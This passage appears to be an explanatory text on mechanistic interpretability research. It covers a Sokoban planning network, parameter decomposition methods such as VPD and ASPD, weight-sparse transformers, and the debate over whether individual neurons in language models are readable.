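Unlike modular addition, the puzzle game Sokoban requires a network to choose actions. The player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish, and a good player has to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a network that chooses actions. The network learned Sokoban by trial and error over two billion moves, without being given a search program or a simulator of the game. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, carrying its activations over from one move to the next.

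Those activations form 96 channels, each a grid laid over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found that many directly represent planned moves. For example, a high value on one square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. Having both lets the network plan to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across it.

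To check this, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6% when they did it to the 59 channels they had linked to paths, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. They also rewrote channels to make the network choose a different move, which worked 86% of the time for the box channels and 53% for the channels that represent the player's path. Using probes trained in earlier work had succeeded 83% and 21% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

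All that establishes what the network represents. To find out how it makes the plan, they turned to the weights. The network applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square of the board, so one kernel describes what happens everywhere and on every level. Taufeeque and colleagues traced these parts of the planning to particular kernels:

- **Starting a path.** Kernels that read the picture of the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
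- **Extending it.** Other kernels copy the activation one square further along, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the two ends meet. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so paths turn mainly when they cannot go on.
- **Stopping and backtracking.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extending kernels pass these back along the path too, which erases its last steps and lets an alternative take over.
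- **Choosing between paths.** Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the strongest wins.

They also followed the finished plan through to the channels that determine the next move.

Interventions support some parts of this account more than others. When the researchers removed the weights through which two directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active. Making the negative values at obstacles positive prevented backtracking in 85% of tested cases for the long-range channels, but in only 49% for the short-range ones. The researchers think the lower figure is partly because negative values in the short-range channels also have other uses.

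The most impressive test checked whether the network compares path lengths. The network usually takes the shortest path, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, this is only because shorter paths connect sooner, and it never compares lengths. They built a level with one path of 13 steps and another of 7, and set the activations so that both were two squares from completion. The network took the longer path. When the longer path instead had three squares left and the shorter one two, the network took the shorter path.

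Understanding the kernels also let the researchers fix a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded before they connected. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 kept the paths going, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level that it had previously failed. Larger factors made it unreliable. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points, though they checked these mostly by an automatic method.

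Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that their account is partial. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but they can't explain how or when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason. They also studied only one network design on one game, so they don't know whether a transformer trained on Sokoban would plan the same way.

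## Can a language model's weights be split into working parts?

The Sokoban network was easier to take apart because its design already divided the weights into small grids, each linking one channel to another. A language model keeps its weights in large matrices, and even in a small model a single matrix can hold over two million of them. Nothing in such a matrix marks where one mechanism ends and another begins. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and several attention heads may share a job, so the obvious division into neurons and heads may not separate the mechanisms. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that use training to find better parts.

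### Many ways to cut one matrix

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. In the simplest kind of matrix, called rank-one, every row is a multiple of the same row. For example, the rows might be (4, 2, 1) and (8, 4, 2). If the inputs are Ana's three cues, the first output is her total points, calculated as in Procedure B, and the second is twice that total.

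A rank-one matrix therefore reads a single quantity from its input and writes it to its output in fixed proportions. The matrix equals uv<sup>T</sup>, where v is the direction it reads, here (4, 2, 1), and u is the direction it writes, here (1, 2).

Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, but there are endlessly many ways to choose them. Take a matrix that turns the inputs x and y into the outputs 3x + y and x + 3y. Here are two ways to split it:

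| Split | One piece | The other piece |
|---|---|---|
| By input | reads x, writes 3x and x | reads y, writes y and 3y |
| By sum and difference | reads x + y, writes twice that to both outputs | reads x − y, writes it to the first output and its negative to the second |

Both splits give the right outputs for every x and y, so the weights and outputs give no reason to prefer one over the other, but the inputs the network actually receives can. If x and y are never both non-zero, the first split needs only one piece at a time, while the second needs both. If x and y are always equal or opposite, the reverse is true.

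The choice is much wider in a language model. Many researchers believe in superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. To allow for this, parameter decomposition can use more pieces than a weight matrix has rows or columns.

### Four demands on the pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set out four demands that pieces should meet before they are good candidates for a network's mechanisms:

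- The pieces add up to the network's weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing the pieces that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Because the pieces must add up to the original weights, any selection of them is a set of weights that the same network could have had. Many rival methods instead train a substitute with a different design. The pieces must also be simple, because otherwise the entire network could count as one piece. It is less obvious why unneeded pieces should be removed in every combination, since removing them all at once seems a good enough test.

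### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues answer this with a deliberately useless decomposition. For each training input, they invent a piece of weights that gives the network's output on that input, and label it as needed only for that input. They then add a leftover piece, equal to the original weights minus all the invented pieces, and label it as never needed. The pieces add up to the original weights, and keeping only the piece needed for a training input reproduces the network's output on it. But the decomposition is only a table of inputs and outputs. It doesn't show how the network computes anything, and it has no piece for a new input.

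The smallest possible case is a network with a single weight of 3, which triples its input. Suppose the training data contains only the inputs 1 and 2. The table then has a piece of 3 for the input 1, another piece of 3 for the input 2, and a leftover piece of 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. For the input 1, the right output is 3:

| Pieces kept | Total weight | Output for the input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The piece for 1 | 3 | 3 |
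| All three pieces | 3 | 3 |
| The pieces for 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 |
| The piece for 1 and the leftover | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the tests most people would think of, and the table passes both. It fails only when some of the supposedly unneeded pieces are removed and others are kept. A sensible decomposition of this network has one piece of 3, which both inputs need.

Requiring the pieces to be simple would not rule out the lookup table. For any input to a matrix, there is a rank-one piece that responds to the input's direction and produces the same output for that input as the whole matrix would.

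The labels here specify which piece each input needs, and all the computation goes into choosing them, as with the program that always outputs zero but supposedly tests for primes. Requiring that the other pieces be removable in any combination prevents this, because the output must be correct even when someone partly ignores the labels and keeps some of those pieces.

The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of pieces is enough for one sentence and a second set is enough for another, the two sets together should still work on both. Researchers could then build up from single sentences to a general account of, say, how the model closes brackets.

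### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each piece was a complete set of weights for the network, so a thousand pieces took up a thousand times the memory. APD also relied on attributions, which estimate a piece's influence from how the output would respond to a tiny change in that piece. These estimates can be very inaccurate for a large change, such as removing the piece.

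Later that year, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) replaced these with rank-one pieces of single matrices. It also trained a second network to predict each piece's importance on a given input, as a number g from 0 to 1. To check the predictions, SPD multiplied each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while a piece with an importance of 0 can shrink to any fraction of itself. If the output changes, training adjusts the pieces and the predictions.

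Random removal was too weak a test, because the output might survive nearly every random combination and still fail badly on a few. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations, they found some that made the output worse than random. Their own method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore trains the pieces to withstand an adversary that adjusts the values of r step by step to do as much damage as possible.

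VPD also discourages pieces that combine two unrelated jobs, which a single rank-one piece can do if the two jobs rarely come up together. The penalty is slightly larger for one piece needed on half of all inputs than for two pieces each needed on a quarter, so training favors putting the jobs in separate pieces.

The adversary can also be too strong. If a network stores many mechanisms in superposition, the idle ones each add a little noise, and most of it cancels out. An adversary that removed only the pieces with negative noise would leave the positive noise to add up, which could change the output even if the decomposition were correct. When the researchers evaluate VPD, they make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't easily tailor them to the noise in any one text.

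The network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, as implied by its published dimensions. That is eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues were trying to explain, and the network can use later words in the text as well as earlier ones. A network of that size could do much of the computing itself and pass on the results through its choice of pieces. The main protection against this is removing pieces in any combination, so confidence in the method depends heavily on how well the pieces withstand the adversary.

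### Ten thousand pieces of a small model

The language model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on a broad collection of text and decomposed 24 of its matrices, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which training used about 10,000. The average token needed 205 of the pieces used, or about 2%.

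To measure how much the pieces capture, the researchers found the point in the original model's training when it predicted text equally well. With all the pieces except the leftovers, that point was 82% of the way through training. With only the pieces that each token needed, it was between 8% and 12%, depending on the cut-off for "needed". The only comparable figure they knew of was 10%, for a different method that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Using just the needed pieces raised the loss only from 2.71 to about 3, because models learn fastest early in training. But the resulting model is still noticeably weaker than the original, and may be missing some of what the original learned later.

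Many pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another to words that place things in time, such as "December" and "2002". To test this more systematically, the researchers gave a language model several texts in which a piece was important and one in which it was not, and asked the language model to identify the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

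The researchers compared the scores with those of transcoders. A transcoder is a wider substitute for a layer of neurons, trained to imitate the layer while using only a few of its own units at a time. VPD's pieces scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The pieces scored better than transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output.

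Whether VPD is more accurate than transcoders depends on how the two are trained. When the researchers replaced all four layers of neurons at once, VPD did less damage than the usual transcoders for the same number of active parts. But VPD had the advantage of being trained on the final output, while the transcoders were trained layer by layer. When both were trained the same way, some transcoders did better, raising the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

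Those transcoders did well only under the conditions in which they were trained. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. When the researchers swapped the conditions, the loss rose by between 1.6 and 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. The transcoders had evidently learned to correct for one another's errors, which the original network does not do. VPD's steadier result is therefore more useful for learning the network's own procedure, even though the transcoders did better under their training conditions.

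VPD also seems to avoid a mild form of the lookup table, in which a method with more capacity splits one general feature into many narrow ones. In one transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a transcoder with eight times the capacity. The figure was 2.7% between two versions of VPD with the same eightfold difference. The number of pieces VPD used hardly changed with capacity.

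### Jobs that several heads share

Each attention layer in this model has six heads. At every position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and all earlier ones. The matches determine which positions the head collects information from. Researchers usually study heads one at a time. In the second layer, one head appears to specialize in the previous token, which receives around 60% of its attention.

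VPD instead found one query piece and one key piece that nearly every token needs, both with substantial weights in several heads. Their interaction is strongest for tokens that are close together. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had been attending to them. Removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. Several heads therefore share this function, and the head that seemed to specialize in it was only the most noticeable of them.

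Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when the sentence has a phrase like "it is" or "there seems". It works with two key pieces, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together they help the model detect these phrases, which tend to be followed by different text than "she is" or "they seem".

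The pair that detects "it" can connect "is" with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This part of the model apparently detects an "it" somewhere earlier without checking whether it is the subject of the verb, although later layers may correct the mistake. Someone who saw only good predictions after "it is" might suppose that the model does check. Here, studying the weights gives a more specific account of the step than the model's ordinary outputs would.

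### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that would still predict "her". At first, they required only that the set do so with everything else removed. They found six pieces, which form two routes through the network.

Four of the pieces carry information about gender. Neurons in the first layer pick up something female about "princess", and attention in the last layer moves this information to the position of "lost", where the model makes its prediction. The other two pieces, in the neurons of the third layer, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

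The account is short and easy to understand, and the six pieces are also enough to predict "her" after "The lady lost". But in the original sentence they give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with the full model's 0.586, because they leave out the parts of the network that favour other words. When an adversary could put back any mixture of the discarded pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005.

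The researchers then repeated the search with the adversary included. This time the search kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could reduce the probability only to 0.443. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

The short account is still partly right. Removing the last piece of the gender route from the full model makes "his" the top prediction. The researchers also analysed "The prince lost". The adversarial search kept 160 pieces for that sentence, 95 of them shared with the princess sentence. When they ran the princess sentence with only the six pieces that suffice for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

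Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the published work on circuits (small parts of a network said to carry out one task) has the same problem as their six-piece version, because it tests a circuit only with the rest of the network switched off. This serious criticism applies to any study that treats good performance by a few parts as proof that the rest don't matter.

The larger count may be too high, because an adversary working on a single sentence can exploit that sentence's noise. VPD normally limits this by using many texts at once. The researchers tried to compensate by letting the adversary control only pieces that were important somewhere in the sentence, but it is hard to know how many of the 150 pieces were included because of noise.

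### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

If researchers are right about what a piece does, they should be able to change the model's behaviour by editing that piece. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ":(". They found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon but mostly not to the same character elsewhere, and they chose one to edit.

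The researchers kept the direction that the piece reads and replaced the direction that it writes with one that strongly promoted the letter "o". The model would then turn emoticons into surprised faces, ":o". A rule that always put "o" after a colon would not have worked, because colons have many other uses.

For comparison, they used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to the weights. They applied it to the same matrix, with training that rewarded "o" in emoticons and penalised changes to the surrounding text. The researchers measured side effects on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general:

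| Fine-tuning examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | less than the manual edit | more than the manual edit |
| 947 | less than the manual edit | less than the manual edit |

So ordinary fine-tuning works better than the edit if it has enough examples. The researchers also say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to it. But the edit required no training examples, and the examples for fine-tuning came from the decomposition, since the researchers used the piece to find the emoticons.

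The edit shows that the piece can detect emoticons and that what it writes can reach the output. But the researchers overwrote the direction it originally wrote, so the result doesn't establish what the piece contributed before the edit. Removing the piece, or swapping its output on a happy emoticon with its output on a sad one, would test that more directly.

### When the adversary keeps searching

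VPD's pieces reproduce the original model's predictions less accurately as the adversary takes more steps. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is 0 when the two are identical. They compared the original model's predictions with those of the model after the adversary had removed pieces.

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence |
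|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the predictions are therefore far worse than assigning every token equal probability, although the adversary has changed only the pieces and fractions of pieces that VPD labelled as unneeded. The adversary also had to use the same choices for 128 texts, so noise in one text is unlikely to explain the result.

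Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their pieces are less robust than they would like, and they expect training against better adversaries to help. They don't want complete robustness, because of the noise problem, but they have no principled way to decide how much is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that the pieces should withstand the removals and edits people actually intend to make. That seems reasonable for editing a model but less satisfactory for finding out what the model does, because the answer would then depend partly on what someone planned to do with the model.

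Even a perfectly robust set of pieces would not be a procedure. The researchers traced the princess sentence through the network using attribution graphs. These graphs record how strongly each piece influenced later ones but not the rule that determined its influence, so nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone.

The researchers say they have found candidates for the parts that carry out the model's steps but have not yet explained its full computation. Much of the unexplained computation happens in the neurons, where contributions from many pieces combine in a non-linear way. Early measurements, which the researchers call crude, suggest that most pieces interact with only a few others.

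VPD also does not find the same candidates every time. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the average similarity was only 0.28, where 1 means identical. Untrained pieces scored 0.01, so the runs had something in common. Similarity rose to about 0.5 when the researchers compared the directions that pieces read separately from the directions they write, but the features of the usual transcoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

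### Using activations to narrow the choice

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduces Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). The weights alone don't determine which pieces to choose, so ASPD also requires each piece to correspond to a feature, which is a direction in the model's activations that represents one recognisable property.

Ideally, one would remove every piece and measure the effect on every feature, or the reverse, and prefer pieces connected to only a few features. For the largest model studied, that would mean testing over a billion pairs at every training step. ASPD builds in the connection instead. It trains a small network, called an encoder, that describes the activations at each token with a short list of active features. Each feature has its own rank-one piece, which is switched on exactly when the feature is active.

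Training pushes the active features to reproduce the activations and the active pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix. In the example with x and y, suppose the activations contain one feature for the sum and another for the difference. Those features would give ASPD a basis for splitting the matrix by sum and difference, even though the weights fit the other split equally well.

Because ASPD compares its pieces with the output of one matrix, and not with the final output of the model, it is easier to train on deep models. Cao and colleagues applied it to one matrix in each of three models, including Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They decomposed an attention matrix from the middle of that model into 36,864 pieces, of which an average token used 32. They also trained their own version of VPD on the same matrices and gave both methods the intruder test, where guessing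 again scores 0.20:

| Model | ASPD | VPD | VPD without importances below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

VPD performed close to chance on the two larger models, perhaps partly because of how it was tuned. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD is very sensitive to how heavily it penalises important pieces, and that this setting often needs adjusting for a new model. Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three models. They also tried a version that adjusted the penalty automatically, but it did no better.

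The link to activations may not fully explain ASPD's scores either. Cao and colleagues showed that an ordinary transcoder can also be treated as a parameter decomposition, with its own weights as the pieces. The transcoder scored 0.60 on Qwen-3-8B, about the same as ASPD, but only 0.29 on Gemma-2-2B.

They also tested whether the pieces allow precise edits. They chose a feature in the matrix's output, removed the pieces that most affected it, and measured what share of the total change across all features was in the chosen one. With ASPD on Qwen-3-8B, that share was 6.7 times as large as when they removed random pieces, while with VPD it was no larger. But the pieces are still far from being separate working parts. Even with ASPD, the share was only 5.3%, so nearly all of the change was in features they had not meant to alter.

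ASPD gets these results by dropping two of VPD's requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and the unneeded ones don't have to be removable in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to the transcoder version, the results generally got worse. They acknowledge that requiring removability in any combination prevents a method from splitting one mechanism into many narrow pieces, and they leave including it to later work. ASPD has far too few pieces to memorise all its training text, but nothing in its training prevents this kind of splitting, which is a milder form of the lookup table.

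GPT-2 small, the only model that Cao and colleagues decomposed completely, may show signs that a language model's weights can be split into working parts. They split its 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces and studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that matter for this task. In one of them, the second "John" attends to the word after the first "John". Cao and colleagues found a query piece that responds to names and a key piece that responds to words that follow names, and removing both eliminated this attention pattern.

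That is good evidence that the two pieces take part in the step. But the head has to find the word that followed "John" in particular, and they found no piece specific to that. They found many pieces for words that follow a name, only a few of which mattered for the task. They could not tell whether these pieces were fragments of one mechanism or had distinct jobs not yet identified.

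## Are individual weights and neurons already readable?

Parameter decomposition replaces a network's own weights and neurons with parts found by further training. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to avoid this step by training networks whose individual weights are easier to read. Researchers at Goodfire argue that the step is unnecessary even for ordinary language models, because their neurons are mostly readable already.

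### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages spreading one job over many neurons.

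The researchers looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used further training to find the smallest set of parts that still did the task well when every other part was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts severely damaged performance on the task.

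In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's activation as its key, so the current position collects information from wherever the quotation opened.
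3. What it collects is the second neuron's activation. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues checked what the parts do by changing their activations. The circuit is a complete procedure, with a known part for each step.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or, if the list sits inside another list, with two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. One opening bracket in 10 tokens gives the same average as two in 20, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. It did, and so did the full model. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because a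 model that counted brackets would not be expected to fail on longer lists.

Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In a comment on leogao's forum post announcing the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. He presumed those would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

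### When pruning finds the wrong rule

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the difference was weaker and less consistent on the third. But Drori found that searching for a circuit can produce one the model doesn't use.

One task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 parts, so the nonsense task was harder, but it is worrying that a small circuit could do it at all.

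Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names had opposite genders in every sentence Drori used for pruning, so two rules always gave the right pronoun: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have been following the first rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did the task well. Many of those circuits followed only the second rule.

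A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems with parameter decomposition, explained that this can happen because someone free to remove many parts can choose ones whose effects cancel out in the way needed to get the right answer. The commenter proposed the same remedy VPD uses, an adversary that puts some of the removed parts back.

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori also set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that matching a pronoun would then have taken about 100 parts. The objection to pruning applies less to the bracket result than to the others, because the model also made the predicted mistake before it was pruned.

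### Does the sparse model explain the ordinary one?

Nobody is likely to use a weight-sparse model for real work. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running one takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need for special training a downside that the team accepted because it makes the circuits so clean. The value of the work therefore depends largely on whether the circuits resemble those of dense models.

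Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and linked the two with "bridges", which translate the activations at each layer of one model into those of the other. The training objective rewarded reproducing the dense model's predictions when a run switched between the models partway through.

The researchers then gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the activation that records the type of mark to the value it would have for a single mark. They translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", worked less well.

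This is good evidence that the dense model represents and uses the type of quotation mark, but weaker evidence that it follows the same steps as the sparse model, because different procedures could share this one intermediate value. Training also shaped the sparse model and its bridges to work with this dense model, so some success at translation was to be expected. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also found that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that those models average too, though other mechanisms could also weaken as the text gets longer.

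*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a weight matrix from an existing model as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which avoids the need for a second model. The paper does this for one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters and for all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small. But this is another learned way of splitting the weights, so it again raises the question of why we should prefer one split to the others.

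### One weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else for another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a description that holds across all of a model's training text.

In one study, researchers set a single weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. Based on those places, a language model wrote up to 100 short computer programs, each a candidate description of where the weight should matter. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, the best description was that it should matter when the current word is "import" or "from".

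To test a description, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the description applied. Suppose the model's loss is 2.00 with the weight and 2.10 without it. If restoring the weight only in the described places brings the loss down to 2.01, the description accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. Restoring it only in the other places should then recover little of the effect. A description passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, the described places recovered at least 75% of the effect, and the other places recovered at most 25%.

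Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report in their abstract that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have such a description. Their detailed results show how much the share depends on the strictness of the test. These are the percentages of non-zero weights that passed on text the language model had not seen when it wrote the descriptions:

| Model | Passed on one sample | Passed reliably across ten samples |
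|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages also varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same. Sparse training clearly makes individual weights easier to describe. The gap may exist partly because a single weight in a dense model rarely has much effect, and small effects are hard to tell from noise.

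The descriptions can be specific. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and each of its nine incoming weights has its own description, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But nearly all the descriptions concern the current token or its immediate neighbours. None refers to anything the model would have to keep track of, such as being inside an open quotation, partly because the researchers' format could hardly express such things.

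Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their test shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. Suppose a network choosing between Ana and Ben outputs only a name, and a researcher removes the reference cue. Under Procedure A, the network then goes straight from experience to language. Under Procedure B, it adds up 4 points for experience and 1 for language. Under both procedures, removing the cue affects the choice in the same 12 of the 64 pairings, those in which the applicants match on experience and differ on the reference, and language doesn't favour the applicant with the reference. The researcher could therefore identify every case in which the reference matters and still not know which procedure the network follows. A network that also gave a probability for each applicant might reveal more, because under Procedure B the reference changes the gap between the applicants'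 scores even when experience decides the choice.

### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Neurons in a dense model might have clear descriptions even if few of its weights do. For years most researchers doubted this because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, as superposition would predict.

Cammarata helped establish this view and now thinks it was wrong. The best-known examples came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars, and according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both have. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata objects that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination.

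He blames the network's messy last layer on its architecture and on weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions have broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions have one for each kind.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% had two related functions. About 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

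The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as offshoots that neurons grow during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Another neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. The auditing tool mistakenly listed some of this neuron's activations as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata says the figure varies with such choices and should be treated as a rough pointer. He kept it partly because early readers felt lost without a number.

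Correcting the count this way is risky because anyone who looks hard enough can usually find a connection between two unrelated things, so the rules for what counts as related need to be fixed in advance. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's, since most neurons could each have one recognisable function even if almost nothing were known about how they work together.

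Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. She doesn't expect it in MLP neurons, where she thinks it would cause too much interference. One of her reasons is that VPD found fewer working pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

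### From labelled neurons to a judgement

Cammarata and his colleagues have since published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because even a vague description can separate a relevant passage from a random one.

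A harder test was to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token and replace the real ones with the predictions. This undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions, but find that most have one function that matters far more than the rest.

A description of what activates a neuron can leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. The automatic description of when it activates doesn't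 mention John at all. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though these mostly have to do with that fact. So a model may need many readable neurons for even a simple answer, and the more it needs, the harder the computation is to follow. Tigges and colleagues report that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raises the model's loss by only 2.9%. They kept the strongest activations instead of searching for a convenient set, so cancelling effects are less of a worry than in Drori's circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders, which learn a separate list of features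 from the activations.

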